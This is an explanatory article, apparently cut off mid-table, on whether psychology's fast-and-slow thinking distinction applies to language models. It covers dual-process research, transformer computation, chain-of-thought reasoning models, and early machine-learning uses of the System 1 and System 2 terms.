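# Does the distinction between fast and slow thinking apply to frontier language models?

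## Where the fast and slow distinction comes from, and what a language model does

Dual-process theories in psychology explain human thought using two types of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Psychologists often call the fast type System 1 and the slow type System 2, names that Daniel Kahneman popularized in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. AI researchers and companies now apply the same terms to large language models. They usually describe a model that answers immediately as doing System 1 thinking, and one that first writes out some reasoning as doing System 2 thinking.

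Whether the distinction between fast and slow thinking applies to language models depends on what psychologists meant by the two terms and on what a model computes when it produces an answer. This section starts with the psychology because the terms took their meaning from particular experiments.

### Card choices and the reasons people give

The general idea is much older than the experiments. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, trace it to Plato, who pictured the soul as a struggle between reason, passion and desire. Evans, in *Dual process theories*, adds Freud as a forerunner and concludes that no modern author can be considered its original source. From the 1970s on, several groups of psychologists developed their own versions while working on problems in their own fields.

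In the study of reasoning, the starting point was a puzzle devised by the British psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. The participant must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only a card with an A and no 3 can break the rule. The A might not have a 3 on its other side, and the 7 might have an A. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because no letter on its other side could break the rule. Most people nevertheless pick the A and the 3, or the A alone. *In two minds*, a 2003 review by Evans, puts the share who get it right at 10 to 20 per cent.

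Jonathan Evans, who worked with Wason, thought that people were choosing cards largely because the rule mentioned them. He had named this tendency matching bias by 1972. One way to test it is to add a "not" to the rule, so that it reads "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other." The A and the 3 are now the correct cards, since an A with a 3 behind it would break the rule. People still tend to choose the A and the 3, so they get this version right. On Evans's account, they are still matching cards to the rule rather than reasoning any better.

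Wason and Evans (1975) then looked at how people explained their choices. Participants showed no awareness of matching. They appealed to the instructions, saying they had chosen their cards to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious process had picked the cards and that conscious reasoning had then supplied a justification. The paper's title contained the first use of the term "dual processes" in this field, according to *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008). In a follow-up, Evans and Wason told separate groups that one or another solution was correct and asked them to justify it. People found reasons for whichever solution they had received and were generally very confident in them.

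In the first dual-process experiments, the verbal, conscious process came after the choice and explained it wrongly. It caught no mistakes, which fits poorly with the idea of slow thinking as the part of the mind that catches them.

### Attention, association and rules

Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin drew a similar distinction in 1977 from studies of visual search. Their participants memorised a few characters and then watched for them in a rapid series of displays. In one condition, the characters to look for and the characters to ignore never swapped roles. With enough practice the search became automatic, and extra characters in the display slowed people down very little. In the other condition the roles kept changing. The search stayed laborious however long people practised, and each extra comparison took more time. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human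 Information Processing*, called the two modes automatic detection and controlled search, and argued that they differ in kind.

The same change happens outside the laboratory when people learn to read. A beginner may need a few seconds for each letter, while an expert takes in about 25 letters a second and has attention left over for the meaning. "Automatic" here describes something that used to take effort and that practice has made easy. Evans points out that theories of reasoning need a broader sense of the word, because people can learn to predict or control a complicated system without ever having known a rule they could state.

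Steven Sloman, in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), described the division as one between two ways of computing. An associative system works by similarity and by what has tended to occur together. A rule-based system works on symbols that have logical content and variables, so one rule can cover cases that do not resemble each other. Sloman's main point was that the two can give different answers to the same problem at the same moment, as when a whale still looks like a fish to someone who knows it is a mammal.

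### The names, and the properties attached to them

By the late 1990s psychologists had proposed many such pairs, including heuristic and analytic, implicit and explicit, and experiential and rational. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, grouped them under two deliberately neutral names, System 1 and System 2, in a 1999 book. He and Richard West used the names again in a widely read article the next year.

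Stanovich and West mainly studied differences between people. They found that participants with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, more often gave the answer required by logic or probability theory across a range of reasoning and decision tasks. On the card puzzle, the strength of this link depended on the version. In one version, the participant plays a police officer in a bar, where anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The cards show a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. This has the same logical structure as the A-and-3 problem, yet about 75 per cent of participants in a 1982 study by Griggs and Cox solved it, by picking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The difference in SAT scores between people who solved the puzzle and those who didn't was much larger for the version with letters and numbers than for realistic versions like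 this one. On the dual-process reading, everyday knowledge cues the right answer in the bar, and only the abstract version requires people to reason it out.

Kahneman came to the subject from research on judgement and decision making. In the 1970s, he and Amos Tversky catalogued the rules of thumb people use to estimate probabilities and the errors that result. Kahneman and Shane Frederick recast that work as a dual-process theory in 2002, and the 2011 book presented it to general readers. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* retells one of the book's illustrations of System 1, in which the words "banana" and "vomit" appear side by side. Before deciding to think about anything, the reader pictures something unpleasant, feels slightly surprised and begins to form a causal story. Kahneman illustrated System 2 with tasks such as multiplying 17 by 24, which most people can do in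 their heads only by working through the steps and remembering partial results.

Kahneman describes the two systems as if they were characters with habits and abilities, but he calls them useful fictions and says that no single part of the brain corresponds to either. He writes this way because, he argues, readers follow a sentence about what an agent does more easily than a description of properties. So Kahneman, from whom most people know the terms, never claimed that the brain contains two separate mechanisms.

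Psychologists have attached a long list of properties to fast and slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, collected these properties, kept only a few as defining, and treated the others as features that often accompany them. They also preferred the older names Type 1 and Type 2.

| Property | Type 1 (System 1) | Type 2 (System 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | | |
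| Working memory | Does not need it | Needs it |
| Mode of operation | Autonomous | Separates suppositions from beliefs; simulates possibilities |
| **Often found together** | | |
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Capacity | High | Limited |
| Order of steps | In parallel | One after another |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Basis | Association | Rules |
| Content | Tied to context | Abstract |
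| Usual result | Biased answers | Answers that meet the norms of logic or probability |
| Cognitive ability | Unrelated | Correlated |
| **Only in theories of two evolved systems** | | |
| Origin | Old, similar to animal thought | Recent, distinctively human |

Working memory is the small store where a person briefly keeps and manipulates information, such as a carried digit in mental arithmetic. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no attention to keep going. Cognitive decoupling is Stanovich's term for the ability to separate suppositions from beliefs, which lets a person work out what would follow if something were true while remembering that it may be false.

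Evans and Stanovich do not include speed in their definition. They say people commonly make the mistake of believing that a fast process must be Type 1, or that Type 1 processes cause all errors and Type 2 processes produce all correct answers. An argument that a machine has a System 2 because it takes longer or gets more answers right therefore relies on properties they consider optional. Other psychologists doubt that even the shortened definition distinguishes two kinds of thinking.

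They gave up the word "system" because it suggests that exactly two mechanisms lie behind the two types of process. Type 1 alone covers innate responses, practised skills and learned associations, and Stanovich had already started calling it "the autonomous set of systems". Saying that a language model has a System 1 and a System 2 may only mean that it gives quick answers that go wrong in characteristic ways and slower ones that go wrong less often. It could also mean that two types of process produce the answers, or, more strongly, that the model contains two separate mechanisms. Test scores can support the claim about behaviour without establishing what mechanism produces it.

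### A first answer and a possible correction

Theories also differ over how the two types of process interact. In Sloman's theory, they run in parallel and compete. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich hold the more common view, which Evans calls default-interventionist. In this view, fast processes produce a default answer, and slow processes may then accept it, often with little checking, or suppress it and work out a replacement. Kahneman and Frederick add that many wrong defaults arise because people answer an easier question than the one they were asked, usually without noticing.

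The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, because $1.10 splits easily into $1.00 and 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

The algebra is short. Let the ball cost x dollars, so that the bat costs x + 1.00. Then:

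x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents, the bat $1.05, and together they cost $1.10. Almost any adult can follow this arithmetic, and most could check the tempting answer, 10 cents, with one addition. The default-interventionist explanation of the error is that people who give this answer never check it.

Frederick used this problem in 2005 as the first item of the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. The original test has only two others. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? (The tempting answer is 100 minutes. The right one is five, since each machine makes one widget in that time.) And if a patch of lily pads doubles daily and fills a lake on day 48, when did it fill half? (Day 47, though 24 comes to mind first.)

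Scores on the test predict how well people resist a number of other biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. It is less certain exactly what the scores measure, because they also correlate with intelligence and skill with numbers, and some researchers think the test mostly measures those. Studies have also found that between 44 and 51 per cent of research participants had seen the test before, and those participants tend to do better.

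Belief bias is a second standard case, and it has the advantage that the experimenter can vary logic and temptation separately. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Take this syllogism from Evans:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The argument is invalid, though many people accept it and its conclusion is plainly true. In a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes also exist, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The premises do establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people would believe.

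In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard gave students valid and invalid arguments, each with either a believable or an unbelievable conclusion, and asked them to accept only conclusions that had to follow. The students accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56 per cent of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments the figures were 71 per cent and 10 per cent. Both logic and belief affected the students' answers, and belief had a larger effect when the argument was invalid.

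These percentages alone do not show that there are two kinds of process, since a single process could weigh both logic and belief. Better evidence comes from interfering with slow reasoning. If it depends on working memory and takes time, a deadline or a competing memory task should impair logical answers but not belief-based ones. In the experiments of both kinds that Evans cites, people relied less on logic and more on belief. Strong instructions to reason logically have the opposite effect, although they do not remove the bias. The evidence from cognitive ability is more mixed. Participants with higher ability reason more logically overall, but in most of the data Evans reviews, the believability of the conclusion sways them as much as it sways others.

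Brain scans also provide some evidence. Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan scanned people who were judging arguments in which logic and belief conflicted. Correct answers were associated with activity in the right inferior prefrontal cortex, and belief-driven errors with activity in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex. In 2003, Evans took this as very strong support for competing processes. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly two systems, and in his 2008 review Evans doubted that the long list of properties could map onto two.

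### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "ball" is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its basic operation is to assign each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far.

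Nearly all current models do this with a network design that engineers call the transformer. The program first turns every token of the input into a long list of numbers. These lists then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does two things: an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a further step transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

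P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is a forward pass.

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It runs another forward pass on the longer text to get the next token, and repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes. The computer stores results from earlier passes so that it doesn't have to process the old text again, which keeps the work for each new token close to the work for one position.

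In a standard model, each parameter (a number fixed by training) is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. An answer of 10 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion operations. The same answer after 2,000 tokens of working takes about 280 trillion, some 200 times as many. These figures are rough because attention over a very long text adds computation, many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and some systems have a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks in a single pass. Even with these variations, generating a longer text still takes more computation.

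A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. The token after "2 + 2 =" takes about as much as the first token of an answer to a research problem. The model can't run through its layers extra times when a question is hard, so it ordinarily computes for longer by writing more.

Writing more also lets a language model carry out longer sequences of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Within a forward pass, the number of layers limits the length of such a sequence. But each token the program adds to the text enters at the first layer, so the calculation can continue from there.

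Suppose, for example, that a user poses the bat-and-ball problem and asks for only the price of the ball. The model then gives a direct answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it, and must do any calculation that leads to "5" or "10" in the passes up to and including the one that selects the number. If the model instead first writes that the ball costs x, that the bat costs x + 1.00, and that 2x = 0.10, those equations are part of its input by the time it reaches the price, and it only has to divide by two. Text that a model writes before its answer and then reads back as input is called a chain of thought.

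Any capable language model will write a chain of thought if the user asks for one. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. During this training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model to reach a wide audience.

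Many reasoning models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which some companies call a thinking budget or a thinking level. A higher setting makes the model write more before it answers, or raises the limit on how much it may write. The setting doesn't change the model's parameters, and each token still comes from the same kind of forward pass. At high effort, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before a one-line answer, and the user typically waits and pays for all of them.

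## What psychologists dispute about the two systems

Dual-process theory is among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology (Güss and Powell, 2026), but psychologists disagree about whether it is right. Some have called on the field to abandon it. Its defenders no longer use the long list of paired properties as a definition. Anyone who applies the theory to language models therefore has to choose a version of it.

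### The definition that Evans and Stanovich defend

Evans and Stanovich wrote their 2013 paper as a reply to critics. Evans later said they had wanted to give researchers "a strongly argued defence of the theory". The paper became the second most cited paper published in Sage journals that year, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

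Their definition of Type 2 thinking combines two properties that they had emphasised separately. Evans had stressed working memory. People with more working memory capacity tend to do better on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. Reliance on working memory explains why Type 2 thinking usually has several of the optional properties as well. Because working memory can hold only a little at a time, a process that relies on it tends to be slow and to go step by step.

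Stanovich had stressed cognitive decoupling. Keeping suppositions apart from beliefs takes working memory, so the authors regard their definitions as compatible.

Type 1 is a much looser category. It includes innate responses, practised responses and some emotional regulation, and its members may have only their autonomy in common.

Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that range from quick and careless to slow and thorough. They argue that critics who cite this range as evidence against two types have confused types with modes. The same confusion could arise with reasoning models, because a model that does better at high reasoning effort than at low effort shows at most a difference of mode.

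The definition also does not include accuracy. Type 1 processes do well in environments described as benign, where familiar cues are reliable. They do badly in hostile ones, where the cues mislead or other people arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers do. Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are hostile by design, so they exaggerate how often fast thinking fails.

### Whether the properties occur together

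In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the listed properties do not reliably occur together, and that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and rested on weak evidence. The philosopher Richard Samuels uses the term "crossover" for cases where a process has properties from both columns of the list. One of his examples, repeated in Sorensen's *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (2016), is that people who see an Arabic numeral register its size in about a fifth of a second, whether they want to or not. The process looks like Type 1, but Arabic numerals are far too recent for it to be evolutionarily old. Sorensen adds that some of the correlations that do hold are uninformative, since an automatic process is fast almost by definition.

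Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer object that six paired properties can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if the properties always lined up. Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist has claimed they always do, and that no theory in psychology could meet such a standard. A theory of two types needs only one property that every Type 2 process has and every Type 1 process lacks.

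David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism in 2018. They argued that nobody had shown that whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable correlate, and that there were good reasons to expect that they don't. One of their examples is the bat-and-ball problem, in a passage quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post. The answer "10 cents", the best-known example of System 1 thinking, is uncontrollable, in that no experimenter has found a way to make people think of, say, 13 cents first. But it is also intentional, a property assigned to System 2, because it comes to mind only if the person means to solve the problem.

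Five dual-process researchers, including Evans, Stanovich and Wim De Neys, replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had refuted a view that current theorists already reject. In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh quoted passages in which several of the five had described Type 1 processes as fast, effortless and unconscious. They also argued that a defining property that need not correlate with anything cannot yield predictions.

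That last argument is too strong against Evans and Stanovich, because their definition does predict that a competing memory task should impair some answers and not others. But this prediction is itself about a correlation, so the defenders cannot give up every correlation. The argument is stronger against people who see one property and infer the rest.

### One process or two

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also proposed an alternative, which psychologists call the unimodel. In their 2011 paper they argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from applying rules, and that a single theory can explain both. Processes then differ by degree along several scales, and some fall in the middle. On this account, belief bias arises when a rule that favours believable conclusions conflicts with one that favours valid conclusions, so explaining it doesn't require a second kind of process.

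Evans and Stanovich accept that conflict alone shows only that two things influence the answer. But they deny that calling both kinds of judgment rule-based settles anything, since any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, even a neural network that works by association.

Their positive case rests on evidence that the same conditions affect the two kinds of answer differently. In the deadline and memory experiments on belief bias, time pressure and memory load increased the influence of belief. If they had only made the task harder, people would have made more random errors and belief would have had less influence. The effect of ability also depends on the instructions. In a 2010 study by Evans and colleagues, more able participants suppressed their beliefs better than others only when told to reason logically.

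Another argument for two distinct processes comes from Matthew Lieberman's review of brain-imaging studies. In those studies, deliberate thinking activated different brain regions from fast thinking. If deliberate thinking were the same process working harder, the same regions should have become more active.

A defender of the unimodel can answer that people under pressure fall back on rules that take less effort, and the deadline and memory experiments alone don't exclude this. They show that some answers depend more than others on a limited resource, which could be a matter of degree. The imaging results are harder to explain with a single process, though differences in which brain regions are active don't have to mean that there are exactly two kinds of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, argues that the model they finally adopt looks much like the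 single-process model they reject.

### Correct answers that come at once

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, raises two problems that he thinks face both camps. The first is the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce certain answers. On the usual account of the bat-and-ball problem, people who answer "5 cents" first thought of 10 cents and then corrected themselves. Earlier experiments found that correct answers take longer, but the people who gave them may have deliberated from the start rather than beginning with the wrong answer.

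Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested the assumption by asking for two answers to every problem. They ran four experiments with 419 participants in all, using syllogisms and problems about proportions. A problem of the second kind went as follows:

1. The screen shows a sentence stating that a study contains clowns and accountants.
2. Two seconds later a second sentence adds that "Person L" is funny.
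3. After another two seconds the participant learns that there are 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and must decide which Person L is more likely to be.
4. The participant gives the first answer that comes to mind and rates their confidence in it.
5. The problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as they like over a final answer.

The stereotype suggests a clown, while the proportions favour an accountant. In half the problems the two agreed, which gave the researchers a comparison.

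The experiments differed in how they kept people from deliberating over the first answer. One relied on instructions alone. Another set a deadline of three seconds, roughly the time a separate group had needed just to read the problem and click on something. A third occupied participants' working memory by having them remember a pattern of four dots while they answered. The last combined the deadline with the dots.

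The table gives the results for problems in which the tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Proportion problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8 per cent on the proportion problems and 87.6 per cent on the syllogisms had been correct from the start, and the rest were corrections of a wrong first answer. The deadline and the dots did not reduce the share of people who were right both times.

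Guessing cannot explain the results. With only two options, a guesser would be right half the time whether or not the stereotype and the proportions agreed, but people's first answers were right far more often when the two agreed. Individuals also tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next.

People may still deliberate a little within three seconds. De Neys concedes that no deadline could rule this out, because the theory never specifies how long a fast process may take. He also reports that people who answer correctly at once often struggle to explain why, and that they may be responding to surface features that usually go with a valid argument. A fast correct answer therefore need not come from the same steps as a slow one. Deliberation also helps somewhat. In a large 2020 study he cites, restricting it lowered accuracy on a range of such tasks from 62 to 52 per cent.

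*Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* describes a similar pattern outside reasoning puzzles, in the Stroop task, where people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People whose final answer was correct had often been correct from the start.

People who get a problem wrong also seem to sense that something is amiss, which psychologists call conflict detection. They take longer and feel less confident than on matched problems where the tempting answer is right. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) tested this with the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. They were less sure of this answer than of correct answers to ordinary questions, even when a deadline and a memory task left little room for deliberation. Not every study finds such an effect, but where it appears,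 it suggests that the mind processes the competing consideration early, even if that consideration doesn't determine the answer.

### What starts deliberation

The second problem is that dual-process theories lack a workable account of what makes people start deliberating. A common answer is that System 2 monitors for conflict between its own conclusion and the intuitive one. But it can't detect a conflict until it has reached its conclusion, so it must already be running. De Neys argues that adding a third system to detect the conflict doesn't help, because that system would also need System 2's conclusion. Running both systems all the time, as in Sloman's theory, avoids the problem but wastes effort on easy questions. It also means the fast system has to wait for the slow one before their conclusions can be compared.

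His own solution drops exclusivity. Intuition can supply both answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and deliberation starts when the two are close. He writes the uncertainty U as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3 and the person probably just gives the stronger answer. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9, which may exceed the threshold for deliberating. Deliberation then changes the strengths, for instance by suppressing one answer, and stops when U falls below the threshold again. This would also explain how people can sense a conflict and still answer wrongly: one intuition is weaker but not absent.

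De Neys acknowledges that the formula is a sketch. It assigns the same uncertainty to two weak intuitions as to two strong ones. He suggests multiplying by both strengths, but then a problem that prompts no intuition would score zero and never start deliberation, although he wants such problems to start it. He supposes that correct intuitions come from practice, as when a child works out multiplications slowly and later, as an adult, knows the answers instantly, though he says there is little direct evidence for this yet. Psychologists Holford and colleagues propose a further step, in which people who have detected an error weigh the reward for correcting it, and their chance of success, against the effort.

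In August 2026, Beucler and De Neys concluded from this research, in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, that asking people to think harder is an unreliable way to make them less biased. Telling participants to stop and think improves their answers only a little, and even large payments for correct answers do little good. *Thinking in Vain*, a 2026 paper, offers an explanation. In its main experiment, 151 people solved problems that set a stereotype against proportions. Their choices, confidence and response times were consistent with people adding up evidence until they have enough to decide, but giving the stereotype far too much weight. If so, thinking longer mostly adds more of the same skewed evidence. In pooled data from 2,428 participants, longer thinking did not make the most biased people substantially more likely to correct their answers.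 People still rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones, even when told that both are equally accurate, according to PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*.

These findings undermine the idea that mistakes come from fast thinking and that slow thinking corrects them. They leave Evans and Stanovich's definition largely intact, because it never depended on accuracy. De Neys still distinguishes intuition from deliberation, and takes no position on whether they differ in kind or degree.

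### What "applies" could mean for a machine

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same behaviour and still disagree about what produces it. In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) separate research on which inputs lead to which outputs from research on the steps in between. Samuels also separates the claim that properties of thinking form two clusters from the stronger claim that two separate systems produce them, and Sorensen adopts this division. The claim that the distinction applies to a language model can therefore be about the model's behaviour, its types of process or its mechanisms.

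The weakest claim, about behaviour, is that models' direct answers go wrong in the ways that hasty human answers do, and that their answers after a chain of thought do so less often. To test this, a researcher needs problems with a tempting wrong answer and matched problems without one. If the claim is right, errors should cluster on the tempting answer, whereas a model that is merely bad at arithmetic would scatter them. The problems also need to be new, because a model may have read the bat-and-ball problem and its solution many times in training. As in the two-response experiment, the researcher should compare the answers before and after reasoning to see how many were right already. If the results supported the claim, the two terms would be useful descriptions, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer could accept them without changing their theory.

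If the distinction is between types of process, the model's answers must come from processes that differ in kind. Under Evans and Stanovich's definition, a researcher would first have to identify something in the model that does the job of working memory, which could be the chain of thought or the numbers passed between layers. The researcher would then interfere with it, for example by cutting the text short or filling it with irrelevant material. Some answers should get much worse while others hold up, as happens when people reason while remembering dots. If all answers got worse in proportion to the difficulty of the questions, a single process that varies by degree would explain the results just as well. The model should also be able to reason from a premise it otherwise treats as false, without letting that premise affect what it later states as fact.

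The claim that fast and slow thinking use separate mechanisms requires evidence from inside the model. Disabling one set of components should impair deliberate answers but not quick ones, and disabling another set should do the reverse. The basic design of a reasoning model gives no sign of two mechanisms, since every token comes from the same kind of forward pass through the same network, but training could have produced specialised parts within that network. Evans and Stanovich hold that the two types of process must engage distinct systems in the brain, but that there are more than two such systems. An engineer who connects a fast program to a slow one has built two mechanisms, but would still have to show that the slow one does what psychologists mean by Type 2 thinking.

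## The view that direct answers are System 1 and written reasoning is System 2

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) states the usual view among AI researchers, which is that a language model on its own thinks fast and step-by-step methods let it think slowly. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, says that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 closely mimic the deliberate reasoning of System 2.

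The best case for this view rests on autonomy and working memory rather than speed. A model can't interrupt a forward pass to check a premise, so the pass resembles the autonomous processes that Evans and Stanovich call Type 1. Written reasoning resembles Type 2 because it gives the model something like a working memory. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares the text to the notepad a person uses for a mathematical problem. On this view, writing should help most with questions that take more steps than the model can manage at once.

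### How the terms entered machine learning

An early use of the terms in machine learning involved a board game, not language. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The program's neural network, the analogue of System 1, proposed moves immediately, without looking ahead. Its tree search, the analogue of System 2, simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and chose the move it had explored most.

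Their method, Expert Iteration, uses each part to improve the other:

1. The network plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The search examines each position and records how it divided its simulations among the possible moves.
3. Training adjusts a new network to predict those proportions.
4. The new network guides the search, which gets stronger, and the cycle starts again.

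In step 4, the search scores each move by how well it has done in the simulations so far, then adds a bonus:

w × π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and w is a constant, which the researchers set to 100. A move with a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 tries. The network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the simulated results gradually outweigh them.

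A network trained only to imitate a plain search in the board game Hex won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but using that time to double the plain search's simulations would have raised its win rate only to 56 per cent. After further training, the program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. MoHex 1.0 came from a line of programs that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. AlphaGo Zero, which reached the top level in Go, used an independently developed version of the same method.

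The Hex program had two mechanisms because its designers built them separately. Its fast mechanism also learned to play about as well as the slow search it had imitated.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, assigned existing deep learning to System 1 and future deep learning to System 2 in his NeurIPS keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). He thought the networks of the time were poor at handling situations unlike their training data, working out causes, and combining familiar concepts in new ways. One of his examples was a person who escapes from a car by breaking the window with a headrest, a combination they have probably never come across.

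Bengio proposed new designs to fix this. In one, an attention mechanism picks a few items out of a large unconscious state and places them in a very small conscious one. Another divides a network into modules that interact only occasionally, so that a change in the world affects just a few of them. In the lecture's abstract, he argued that System 2 tasks would push networks to discover the high-level concepts that people express in language. Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, still listed generalisation beyond the training data as a missing ability, so a model that writes more but fails on unfamiliar problems would not have met his standard.

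In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a language model's word-by-word choices as "reminiscent of 'System 1'" and added a planning process as System 2. They tested it on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposed next steps and rated whether each could still lead to 24, while an ordinary program kept only the five best partial solutions. This combination solved 74 per cent of 100 hard games.

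Yao and colleagues considered chain of thought one of the methods that needed improving. GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of the games with a chain of thought and 7.3 per cent with a direct answer. In about 60 per cent of the chains, the first step made a solution impossible, and the model continued from its mistake. Yao and colleagues used "System 2" to mean the ability to compare alternatives and go back, which a single chain of thought did not provide.

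In the lecture slides *Intro to LLMs*, Karpathy (2023) used chess to illustrate the same distinction. System 1 proposes moves and is enough for speed chess, while System 2 keeps track of the tree of possibilities in serious competition. According to the slides, language models "currently only have a System 1", and the goal was to "convert time to accuracy", for example through tree search.

The reasoning models that followed searched within the text they generated. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it described the new series as "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that o1 did better on reasoning tasks the longer it thought. Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Brown and two colleagues mentions backtracking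 as well as chains of thought, so o1 could abandon a line of reasoning without a separate program to manage the search.

Brown made the link to System 2 in a talk the following month. According to VentureBeat, he recalled that letting the poker program Libratus think for 20 seconds before each decision had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. The comparison supports the general idea that computing for longer can improve results. But Libratus searched through possible lines of play, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a chain of thought works like human deliberation.

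Within a year, researchers were repeating this view as background. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, write that language models are moving from fast System 1 processing towards slower System 2 reasoning. Their own results fit this description poorly. They inserted tokens that contained no reasoning, such as spaces and full stops, before the point where a model had to answer, and accuracy on question-answering tests rose by up to 12 percentage points in SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a very small model. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* also warns against reading too much into the comparison, since longer answers may succeed simply because each step is smaller, which makes the right continuation more probable.

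### The 2023 study of ten OpenAI models

Hagendorff and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this view. They gave the same kinds of problems to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 500 people. They excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help, leaving 455.

The researchers used 150 new reflection problems, so that the models could not simply recall published answers. There were 50 each in the style of the bat-and-ball, widget and lily-pad problems. One problem describes a colony of bats that doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and asks when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59. The researchers classified each response as right, tempting or other.

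| Reflection problems | Right | Tempting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
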